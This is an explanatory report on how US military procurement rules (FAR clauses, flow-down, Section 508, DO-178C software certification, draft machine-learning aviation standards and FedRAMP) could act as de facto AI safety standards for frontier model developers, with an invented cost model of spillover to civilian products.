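# Military procurement requirements as a de facto channel for AI safety standards

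## How defence buying sets technical rules

Military procurement is how armed forces buy goods and services from outside suppliers. Procurement requirements are the conditions a supplier must meet to win or keep a contract. In July 2025 the United States Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since that September) signed contracts with four developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of such models, so government contracts are one of the few sources of binding federal rules for their developers.

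A contract binds only the firms that sign it, but a buyer's rule can become a de facto standard if suppliers follow it widely even though no law obliges them all to. The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest buyer of technology, and according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center*, its conditions can spread beyond military systems in this way. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, writes that the government has an unusual combination of roles as the largest buyer, the author of the buying rules and the gatekeeper to federal business.

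### From a military need to a contract term

Suppose an army headquarters wants a model that summarises intelligence reports. Its officials first write down the need, then turn it into a requirement that a supplier could meet, then research what the market sells. They then publish a solicitation, which invites bids and explains how the agency will judge them. GSA's *Section 508 and Federal Acquisition Regulation*, a guide from the agency that handles much of the government's common purchasing, links each of these steps to a passage of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rules for US government contracts. The winning bidder signs a contract made up of clauses, many of them standard text from the FAR. After testing, the government formally acknowledges that the product conforms to the contract. This step is called acceptance, and payment usually depends on it.

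Tillipman describes three routes by which policy enters this process from above. First, Congress can pass a statute about what agencies may buy, which officials then write into the FAR. Second, the president can sign an executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, turns the order into a memorandum to agencies, which then amend the FAR or their own supplements to it, such as the Pentagon's DFARS. To act faster, agencies can also issue a deviation, which permits departures from the FAR for a class of contracts, or interim guidance that takes effect before the regulations are updated. Third, an agency can put a condition into a single solicitation without any general rule.

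The second route has already turned an executive order on AI into a contract clause. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", led OMB to issue a memo on "Unbiased AI Principles". The Department of Energy then instructed its contracting officers, in an acquisition letter, to insert an AI clause in the relevant solicitations and contracts. The letter makes compliance "material" to a supplier's eligibility for award and payment, and a supplier that fails to comply may lose the contract. Energy is a civilian department, but the Pentagon buys through the same federal procurement system.

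Testing looks like the weakest part of the process. Tillipman observes that the teams who buy for agencies generally cannot assess a cutting-edge model from scratch because they lack expertise, test environments and access to classified information about threats, so they rely on a central body's assessment when one exists. Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, written a month after the July 2025 contracts, warned that the year's defence policy bill would roll back military tests that establish whether a contractor's promises are feasible and suit the military's needs. A contract clause that nobody tests still has some force because a supplier who lies about compliance runs a legal risk, but the buyer is mostly trusting the supplier's word.

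### Floors, discriminators and flow-down

A solicitation can make the same condition either a floor, which every bid must meet, or a discriminator, which only improves a bidder's score. The headquarters in the example might set a floor by considering only models that a government laboratory has tested for dangerous cyber capabilities, rejecting untested models whatever their price. If it instead made the test a discriminator worth ten points in a hundred, a developer that skipped the test could still win with a model that was cheaper or better at summarising.

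Tillipman thinks the discriminator is often the more powerful of the two at first, because suppliers adjust before anyone has announced a mandate. It can also become a minimum requirement. She cites FedRAMP, the federal scheme for authorising cloud services, and CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, both of which grew out of executive-branch policy and became conditions of sale. They are good examples of this shift but weaker evidence of how often it happens, because preferences that agencies quietly dropped leave no scheme to cite.

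Flow-down means passing a contract requirement from the main contractor to its subcontractors and suppliers. For example, the army might buy logistics planning software that sends queries to a frontier model through the developer's ordinary paid interface. If the army's contract has a flow-down clause on reporting security incidents, the defence contractor selling the software must get the developer to agree to the same requirement, even though the developer has no contract with the army. The Energy Department's AI clause works this way and binds subcontractors at all tiers.

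Contractors have reason to pass requirements down to their suppliers even where no clause requires it. They certify their compliance to the government, and if an AI supplier's failure makes that certification materially false, they can face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover several times its loss. Tillipman argues that contractors will therefore write audits, incident reports and limits on training with government data into their subcontracts and into the terms on which they use a developer's interface. Flow-down does not cover purely commercial deals, so it does not require a developer to give a supermarket what it gives the army.

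### Behaviour, testing and security

What a clause regulates matters as much as how strictly it applies. A behavioural requirement covers what a model does or says, such as when it refuses a request. A testing requirement obliges the supplier to have the model checked, or to give somebody the access needed to check it, but may not set a passing score. A security requirement covers protecting a system, its data or its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) from theft, tampering or outage.

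A behavioural clause might forbid the summariser of intelligence reports to cite a report that does not exist. A testing clause might require a government laboratory to count such citations across a thousand reports before acceptance. A security clause might require the weights to stay on servers in the United States and allow only vetted staff to access them.

A supplier could satisfy the security clause with a model that regularly invents citations. Whether defence contracts make AI safer therefore depends on which kind of requirement they contain. The precedents, FedRAMP and CMMC, both concern security. Tillipman grants that they differ from the assessment of frontier models, though she finds the institutional pattern familiar. Security is also easier to inspect than a model's behaviour. An auditor can look at a server room and a list of who holds the keys, but a model's behaviour changes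 with the wording of a request and with every update, so a check on it goes out of date much sooner.

### When a military rule reaches civilian products

Spillover is the spread of a requirement from military or government sales to products sold to civilians. In a simple model, a supplier facing a requirement has three options: apply it to every customer's product, build a separate military version and leave the civilian product unchanged, or leave the defence market. The first two each have a yearly cost, while the third gives up the yearly profit from defence sales, counted before any cost of meeting the requirement. A supplier that cares only about money picks the option that loses it the least, so spillover occurs when that option is applying the requirement to every customer's product.

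The figures below are invented and describe an imaginary developer that makes $40 million a year from defence sales. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Invented rule | R | S | D | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a record of every change to the model's safety filters | 4 | 15 | 40 | Applies the rule everywhere and keeps 36 of its 40 |
| Answer questions about explosives that the public version refuses | 250 | 15 | 40 | Builds a separate version and keeps 25 |
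| Run the model only in sealed buildings staffed by engineers with security clearances | 900 | 70 | 40 | Leaves, since even the cheaper way of complying would turn a profit of 40 into a loss of 30 |

R is large in the second row mainly because a developer that answered those questions for the whole public would lose customers, face lawsuits and damage its reputation. Engineering adds little to R in this case. R is negative when civilian customers like the feature enough to pay for it, and the developer would then have gained by adding it even without a military rule.

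Most of S, the cost of a separate military version, comes from having a second version at all. Suppose the developer has already built one for the explosives rule and pays its $15 million a year. Adding the record-keeping to that version alone might cost another $1 million, against $4 million for adding it everywhere. The developer would then add it only for military customers, whereas without the existing version it would have been cheaper to add it for everyone. The order in which rules arrive therefore matters, and a supplier that already has a military version is less likely to extend new military requirements to its other customers.

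The model also leaves out the option of staying and fighting over the terms, which Tillipman thinks contractors usually do by lobbying, commenting on drafts, protesting awards and suing. In her account, they rarely stop selling to the customer.

### Section 508 and commercial software

The best-known American case of a purchasing rule changing a commercial market concerns accessibility. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use, unless that would impose an undue burden. The text in the FCC's *Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act* places this duty on the agencies, not on software makers.

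The first version of Section 508, from 1986, had no enforcement mechanism, and agencies applied the resulting guidelines inconsistently for a decade. Congress rewrote it in August 1998 so that people with disabilities could file complaints and lawsuits against agencies that bought inaccessible products. The U.S. Access Board, a small federal agency, then had to define "accessible" in technical terms. It published its *Electronic and Information Technology Accessibility Standards* (2000) that December, ten months after its legal deadline. A final rule in the Federal Register (2001) added those standards to the Federal Acquisition Regulation the following April, and enforcement began in June, nearly three years after Congress rewrote the law.

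Before the rule took effect, the U.S. Access Board had to estimate its cost, which meant guessing how suppliers would respond. *Electronic and Information Technology Accessibility Standards Economic Assessment* (2000) lays out the same three choices as the model above: sell one accessible version to everybody, make a special version for the government, or stop selling to the government. The Board assumed that software makers would choose the first. A software firm spends millions of dollars on the first working copy and a few dollars on each one after that, so it wants to sell as many identical copies as it can, and customers who dislike an accessibility feature can switch it off. The Board expected hardware makers to produce separate federal versions because, for example, an extra handset on an information kiosk adds to the cost of every unit, and some buyers would not want it. The Board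 put the total cost to society at between $177 million and $1,068 million a year, compared with roughly $12.4 billion of yearly federal purchases that the standards affected.

Ruby, who managed regulatory affairs for accessibility at Microsoft, explains in *Federal Regulation Creates Economic Incentives For Competition, Innovation Among Technology Companies* (2003) that the company built only one version of its products for government, business and home users. Features added because of Section 508 would therefore reach all of them, as the Board had assumed. Microsoft also chaired the group that designed the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, a form on which a company describes whether and how its product meets each standard. Companies posted the forms on their websites, where rivals could read them. Many states and universities adopted similar purchasing policies. Ruby also quotes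 a speech by Erkki Liikanen, then a European commissioner, who reported that a European mobile phone maker had named Section 508 as its main reason for considering accessibility at all.

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. The heads of more than 40 technology companies wrote to the president about accessibility in September 2000, and the Board took the letter as one sign that software firms were adding accessibility features faster than it had first expected. Ruby had an interest in presenting the rule as a success that needed no regulation of industry. Suppliers described their own products in the template, and agencies did not always test them, though the Social Security Administration sometimes did for large purchases. In 2004 the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, was still warning that the opportunity would soon pass with little accomplished unless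 officials and companies improved their skills.

Section 508 exempts national security systems, including weapons, intelligence systems and the command and control of forces. The rule spread to civilian software because the whole government, including Pentagon offices, bought the same word processors as everybody else. A chatbot that Pentagon staff use for paperwork resembles that case, but the precedent gives little reason to expect spillover from requirements for a model built into a weapon.

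### How much the defence market is worth

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with limited supervision. CDAO described its approach as "commercial-first". *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. The contracts run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025), so each averages at most $100 million a year.

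The Pentagon contracts are very small compared with these companies' current revenue. OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) and based partly on projected use. Its Pentagon contract is worth at most 0.2% of that. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, so a quarter's share of its contract ceiling is about 0.15% of revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had quarterly revenue of $127.58 billion, according to *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026). A quarter's share of Google's contract ceiling is about 0.02% of that, or 0.08% of the revenue of its cloud business alone.

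When the companies signed, Anthropic's contract was larger relative to its revenue. Six months' worth of the ceiling would have been about 4% of the company's $1.2 billion revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later, half-yearly revenue had reached $16.3 billion, according to the company's stock market filing (described in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and the contract's share had fallen to 0.3%.

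These contracts alone therefore give a small D, smaller still because D is profit and the contract ceilings are revenue. A developer looking only at them would accept cheap rules and refuse expensive ones. But the Pentagon can put more at risk than its own payments, because other agencies and companies that sell to it may follow its lead. After it broke with Anthropic in 2026, a lawyer for the company told a court that private customers in fields as far from defence as pharmaceuticals had asked to pause or cancel their contracts, Axios reported. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 1% of its revenue is $680 million a year, nearly seven times the most that the Pentagon contract could bring in. A threat to even that share of its civilian business would raise D far above the value of the contract. R would rise by the same amount if a rule written for soldiers drove away 1% of civilian customers.

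## DO-178C: certifying aircraft software by level of risk

Aircraft makers and their suppliers follow DO-178C to show regulators that onboard software is safe to fly. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes it, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same text as ED-12C. Unlike FedRAMP and CMMC, it concerns whether software does what it should, and it requires more checking when a failure could cause more harm. Both features make it an attractive model for AI rules. The standard began in civil aviation, and armed forces adopted it later.

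No law requires anyone to follow DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable way to show compliance with airworthiness rules, but not the only one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the same policy in its counterpart, *AMC 20-115D* (2017). A company that prefers another method must convince EASA, for each product, that the method makes the software equally safe. This gives companies a strong reason to use DO-178C, which is a de facto standard.

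### From a hazard to a software level

Engineers first list what each aircraft system does, ask what would happen if it failed or acted at the wrong moment, and grade the severity of the worst outcome. That grade sets the software's level, which sets how many objectives the company must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
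| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that struggles to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slight extra workload, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but six times as many that need an independent check. An objective is a result, such as accurate and consistent requirements, and the company chooses how to achieve it. Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, that the activities described in DO-178C are only suggestions.

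The rigor DO-178C requires depends on the hazard assessment, which comes from a separate safety process. Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, a function that pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down, as "major" in normal flight. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two flights triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the crashes killed 346 people. The software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements rested on a wrong assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

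### Requirements, traces and approval

A simplified, invented example is software that controls an aircraft's spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift after landing. A high-level requirement might be that the spoilers extend when the wheels carry the aircraft's weight and the throttles are at idle, or when the pilot pulls a lever. An unwanted extension just above the runway could cause a crash, so the software is level A.

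Engineers break this requirement into low-level ones that specify, for instance, which sensor the program reads and how often. Programmers write code to meet them, and testers write test cases from the requirements and record the results. The company then documents links, known as traces, between the requirements, code and tests. A reviewer can follow the traces forward to confirm that every requirement has code and a passed test, or backward to find which requirement each line of code serves. If a line serves none, the engineers must remove or justify it. The engineers send any new requirements that come out of the design work back to the safety assessors, who check whether they create new hazards.

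Less critical software needs fewer of these steps. According to Holloway and Graydon, a level D supplier has to show that the high-level requirements faithfully refine those of the wider system and that the finished program meets them. Level C adds the low-level requirements and the software's architecture. Even at level D, the planning evidence comes from five plans, covering certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance.

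Some DO-178C objectives require independence, which means that someone other than the author of an item must check it, and the company must document the separation. The checker can be a close colleague of the author. The regulator provides outside scrutiny by reviewing the evidence at set stages, and it approves the software only as part of an aircraft or a piece of equipment. The FAA also authorises private engineers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, to make some findings on its behalf.

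### Four tests for one decision

DO-178C uses structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised, to determine when testing is sufficient. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision in the code must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome while the others stay fixed.

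The spoiler rule is the decision "(A and B) or C". Its three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A: weight on wheels | B: throttles at idle | C: lever pulled | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | extend |
| 2 | false | true | false | stay in |
| 3 | true | false | false | stay in |
| 4 | true | false | true | extend |

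Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A but give different results, so A affects the decision on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy Level B, since the decision comes out true once and false once. If the programmer forgot the lever and wrote "A and B", the code would pass tests 1 and 2 but fail test 4.

MC/DC saves more tests as the number of conditions grows. Testing every combination of ten independent conditions in a decision would take 1,024 tests, while MC/DC can need as few as 11.

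Tests can achieve full coverage and still miss an error. If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)", the faulty code would pass all four tests with full MC/DC. The spoilers would then not respond to the lever in flight. A different fourth test, with A false and both B and C true, would also have completed the coverage and would have exposed the mistake. Engineers therefore write tests from the requirements and use coverage to find gaps. Code that no test has reached indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that has no purpose.

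### How armed forces came to use a civil standard

RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982 and revised it in 1985. DO-178B, a complete rewrite that added levels, followed in December 1992. A joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee finished DO-178C in November 2011.

For most of the 1980s and early 1990s, the Pentagon had its own software standards. DOD-STD-2167, from 1985, and its 1988 revision, DOD-STD-2167A, specified which development steps contractors had to take, which formal reviews they had to hold and which documents they had to deliver. A separate military standard, MIL-STD-882, covered system safety. Contractors complained about the paperwork and a sequence of steps that suited projects whose requirements never changed.

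In a June 1994 memorandum, Defense Secretary William Perry reversed the Pentagon's general preference for military standards. He told the services to state the performance they wanted and to use commercial standards where they could. Programmes needed a waiver to impose a military specification. Perry was concerned about cost and access to technology, since commercial electronics had overtaken military electronics and special rules kept commercial firms away.

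The Pentagon applied the new policy to its software standards within four years. In December 1994 it replaced DOD-STD-2167A with MIL-STD-498, meant as a stopgap until a civil equivalent was ready. In 1998 it cancelled MIL-STD-498 in favour of IEEE/EIA 12207, the American version of an international standard for managing software of any kind. That standard has no equivalent of levels A to E. Military programmes turned to DO-178B, and later DO-178C, for airworthiness.

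Armed forces had practical reasons to use DO-178C. Many military aircraft derive from civil ones. The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker is based on the Boeing 767, and the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is based on the 737. The same firms make cockpit equipment for both markets, and military aircraft share airspace with airliners. Armed forces generally approve their own aircraft, so a military airworthiness authority takes the civil regulator's place and can accept DO-178C evidence or ask for something else. NATO's standardization agreements also include airworthiness standards.

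In the previous section's cost model, a firm that already follows DO-178C for airliners has paid most of R before the military requires it. Meeting the same standard for a fighter adds little cost, whereas a separate military standard would have made the firm pay for a second process. Defence buyers therefore adopted a standard that civil regulators had already made hard to avoid. The Pentagon has no equally established civil standard to adopt for frontier models.

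### The limits of testing

For catastrophic failures, the usual target in civil aviation is less than one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why no supplier could demonstrate such a rate for software by testing. A simpler rule that set a maximum failure rate and let suppliers prove it by testing would therefore not work for software held to this target.

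Suppose the target is one failure per billion hours, and a system fails at random at exactly that constant rate. A tester running one copy would wait on average a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, for the first failure. Even a billion hours without a failure would be weak evidence that a system meets the target, because a system that fails twice as often still has a 14% chance of getting through them, compared with 37% for a system exactly at the target. To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than the target, the tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years.

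Testing more copies at once shortens the test time proportionally. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Testing to that target would take about 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They thought testers of such expensive systems could rarely afford more than ten copies.

They also examined the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six recorded bug removals. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would bring the program, running at ten inputs a second, to the ten-hour target. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Another shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and combine the versions' outputs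 by voting. The reliability calculation for this method holds only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli found no adequate evidence that they do.

Butler and Finelli's conclusion covers extreme reliability in systems that run continuously. By their figures, if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the target in 1.32 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where it could have measured reliability. Littlewood's view, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, is closer to Butler and Finelli's. He finds that the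 reliability levels anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest".

A language model is easier to test in bulk than a flight computer. A laboratory can run thousands of copies at once, and if a million independent requests produce no failure, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about three in a million. But somebody has to judge a million answers, and Butler and Finelli noted that judging an output often takes longer than producing it. The figure also holds only for requests like those tested, and an enemy trying to make a military model fail would choose different ones.

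DO-178C therefore relies on evidence about how a company built and checked its software, without deriving a failure rate from it. Nobody has fully explained why this evidence is enough. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument behind the standard, they repeatedly found no stated reason why meeting a group of objectives should justify the conclusion, and had to simply assert that it does. Airliners' good safety record gives the method some support, but backup systems, pilots and cautious engineers also contributed to that record.

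### Why neural networks do not fit

A neural network's behaviour comes from weights set in training rather than from rules a programmer wrote line by line. A network trained on 10,000 recorded landings to replace the spoiler code might give the right answer for every one of them. But if pilots in those recordings pulled the lever only at high speed, the network might have learned to respond to speed and ignore the lever. A reviewer couldn't find this mistake by reading the code, because no line of code contains it.

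*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes the DO-178C steps that break down for machine learning. Part of the intended behaviour is implicit in the training data, whereas in conventional software engineers would have written it as requirements. Traces stop at the weights because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Test coverage loses its value because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100% coverage.

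An engineer could instead count each neuron's switching on or off as a branch. But no requirement specifies what an individual neuron should respond to, so a test that switches one on has no correct result to compare with.

Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, but it is difficult to show in advance what it will do with inputs unlike its training data. A smaller problem is that moving a trained model from powerful computers to the limited hardware on board can subtly change its outputs. In *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine learning work, the FAA accepts that the safety of such systems cannot rest on traditional design assurance.

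### The draft standard for machine learning

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards body, has been working since 2019 to replace the missing steps. SAE's half is called G-34 and EUROCAE's half is called WG-114. The committee began by listing the gaps in existing standards, and SAE published the list as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The committee is now drafting a standard numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324.

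The draft adds a development process for the learned part of a system and leaves DO-178C in place for the ordinary software around it. Developers define what the learned part must do, set quality criteria for the data, and divide the data into training, validation and test sets. They then train the model, verify it against its requirements, and check that the version installed on the aircraft still performs like the trained one. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The committee and EASA call this learning assurance.

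According to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It will go no higher than level C, so developers cannot use it for systems that the hazard assessment places at level A or B. It also excludes information security and human factors. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, is left for a second issue.

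Progress has been slow even within these limits. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for a report on reinforcement learning.

### What the regulators accept now

The FAA works case by case. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing safety rules where they can. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and worries that learning systems may adapt in ways that weaken "their original safety profile" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*). Urban Air Mobility News reported that the agency wants to gain experience on experimental aircraft and small drones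 first.

In an early test, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, a job that had required a much heavier conventional calculation. The company chose a level D function because the pilot decides whether to take the advice. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the history of its training data, and test results. The two sides agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved. This is progress, though only for a function whose failure would be a nuisance, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the network still had to meet the usual level of assurance.

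The FAA has also funded research on harder cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* works through the safety argument for a level A network using "overarching properties", a short set of general claims that the developer must support with evidence. It finds that the approach is promising but needs further work. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

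EASA prefers to write general rules first. It sorts AI by how much it leaves to people, from level 0, which only gathers and analyses information, to level 3, which may act with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from DO-178C's levels A to E, which measure the harm a failure would cause. EASA's 2024 guidance focuses on supervised learning completed before deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially refuse learned components in level A or B items.

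In November 2025 EASA proposed its first AI rules, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover AI levels 1 and 2, where the system assists people or works with them, and include unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without known answers (Aviación al Día, 2025, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not answered them by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the rules to each branch of aviation. Separately, EASA (2026) consulted until August on draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and level 3 systems. Such guidance helps applicants prepare but does not grant approval.

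The two regulators also disagree about what to inspect. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and then show that the installed system meets them.

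### What could carry over to frontier models

The first issue of ARP6983 would exclude frontier models, whatever their use, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. Some of DO-178C's older ideas are easier to adopt.

Risk levels transfer well to AI if they apply to a particular use of a model. In aviation, the level depends on what a program does on a particular aircraft. Similarly, the same AI model can draft a canteen menu in one office and summarise intelligence for a commander in another. Only the buyer knows how the model will be used, so the buyer would have to assess the hazard. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An intelligence summary that an analyst checks against the original reports would then need less assurance than one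 that a commander acts on unread. But levels set by use would give a developer little reason to change the civilian product. They also work poorly for dangers that are present whatever the model is used for, such as skill at breaking into computer networks.

Independence is the simplest part of DO-178C to copy. A contract could require that the people who test a model did not train it, and the requirement could get stricter as the risk level rises, as it does from D to A. Because a developer has so much at stake, letting its own employees do the testing looks too weak for the highest-risk uses, and a buyer would want outside testers. Using a second model as the checker is cheaper, but two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, which raises Butler and Finelli's problem again.

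Part of the evidence file would carry over to frontier models. A developer can record which data and training runs produced each version of a model, which tests it passed and what changed in an update. EASA already asks for this kind of history in its guidance, and a buyer could refuse any version that arrives without it. But the file could not contain a complete set of requirements or trace each one to the part of the model that fulfils it. The missing explanation of why the evidence is enough, which Holloway and Graydon identified, would also matter more because frontier models have no long safety record to make up for it. Holloway and Graydon thought an alternative based on assurance cases was feasible. In an assurance case, the developer states a safety claim and sets out the evidence and reasoning for it, so that a reviewer can challenge a weak step.

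How much of the file a defence buyer could obtain depends on its bargaining power. Learning assurance requires a developer to disclose its training records, which are among its most valuable secrets, and the Pentagon's 2025 contracts are small compared with the larger developers' revenue. Tests on the finished model, which the FAA favours, require much less disclosure. Civil regulators can demand more because an airliner cannot carry passengers without their approval, whereas a developer can still sell other customers a frontier model that the Pentagon rejects.

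## FedRAMP: authorising cloud services once for many agencies

Customers usually use a frontier model as a cloud service, sending requests over the internet to servers that belong to the developer or a hosting company. A US agency generally needs such a service to pass through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before putting federal information into it. GSA runs FedRAMP as a civilian programme. The OMB memorandum that now governs it, Young (2024), *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, limits it to unclassified information and excludes national security systems. The Pentagon has nevertheless built its own cloud rules on top of FedRAMP.

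FedRAMP saves agencies from repeating each other's security assessments of cloud services. If thirty agencies want the same email service, one thorough assessment can produce evidence that all thirty can use. This makes FedRAMP an obvious model for assessing AI systems.

### How a service gets through

Suppose a developer wants to sell a chatbot to the Department of Agriculture. Under Rev5, the older version of the process, officials first assess how much harm a breach would do by exposing the department's information, corrupting it or making it unavailable. Limited harm puts the service at the low impact level, serious harm at moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm at high. As in DO-178C, the level determines the amount of work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, safeguards such as locking an account after several failed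 logins. FedRAMP's baselines contain 156 of these controls for low, 323 for moderate and 410 for high.

The developer writes down how it meets each control and hires an outside firm that FedRAMP recognises to test the claims. This process requires more independence than DO-178C does, although the developer still chooses and pays the firm. An official at the Department of Agriculture reads the results and signs an authorisation to operate if the remaining risk is acceptable. FedRAMP's staff then review the file and list the service on a public marketplace.

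Other agencies can now reuse the file. By law they must presume that the security assessment is adequate for uses at the same or a lower impact level. An agency can set the presumption aside if it shows a need for stronger security or finds the file badly deficient. Each agency still signs its own authorisation to operate. FedRAMP (2025) counted 131 new Rev5 authorisations and 350 new cases of reuse in fiscal year 2025.

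The presumption lasts only while the provider keeps up continuous monitoring. Under Rev5, this has meant monthly scans for vulnerabilities, progress reports on fixing them and an annual outside assessment. Agencies have to track the results, and some do it poorly. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Congress's auditors told the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement monitoring and incident response. Reuse makes this lapse easier, because an agency that did not do the original assessment may assume that someone else is still monitoring the service.

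### From a memo to a statute

FedRAMP began in December 2011 with a memorandum from the federal chief information officer at OMB. According to Tillipman, it quickly became, in practice, the requirement for selling cloud services to the government. The FedRAMP Authorization Act wrote this civilian scheme into law in December 2022 as section 5921 of that year's defence bill, the NDAA. In July 2024 OMB replaced the 2011 memorandum with Young's memorandum.

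FedRAMP's published rules let an agency demand an authorisation before awarding a contract only if enough suppliers hold one to allow real competition, or if an exception to the competition rules applies. In July 2026 Veterans Affairs told its buyers that a company could win a cloud contract without an authorisation, according to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026). A winner whose service falls within FedRAMP's scope must still go through the process, so FedRAMP is more a condition for using a service than for bidding.

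The law expires in December 2027 unless Congress renews it. Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform* presents Virginia congressman James Walkinshaw's case for renewal.

A bigger weakness is that FedRAMP may find it hard to refuse an important supplier. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes a 2024 review of one of Microsoft's largest cloud products. For years the company had failed to explain fully how it protected sensitive information moving between servers. The reviewers could not vouch for the product's security, but FedRAMP authorised it anyway. If agencies came to depend on a frontier model, FedRAMP could find its developer just as hard to refuse.

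### Time and cost before and after 20x

FedRAMP says it was in crisis at the start of the 2025 fiscal year. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, about 27 a year, and nearly 90 were waiting. Final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes almost two. A new company could expect the whole process to take two to three years if it found an agency to sponsor it.

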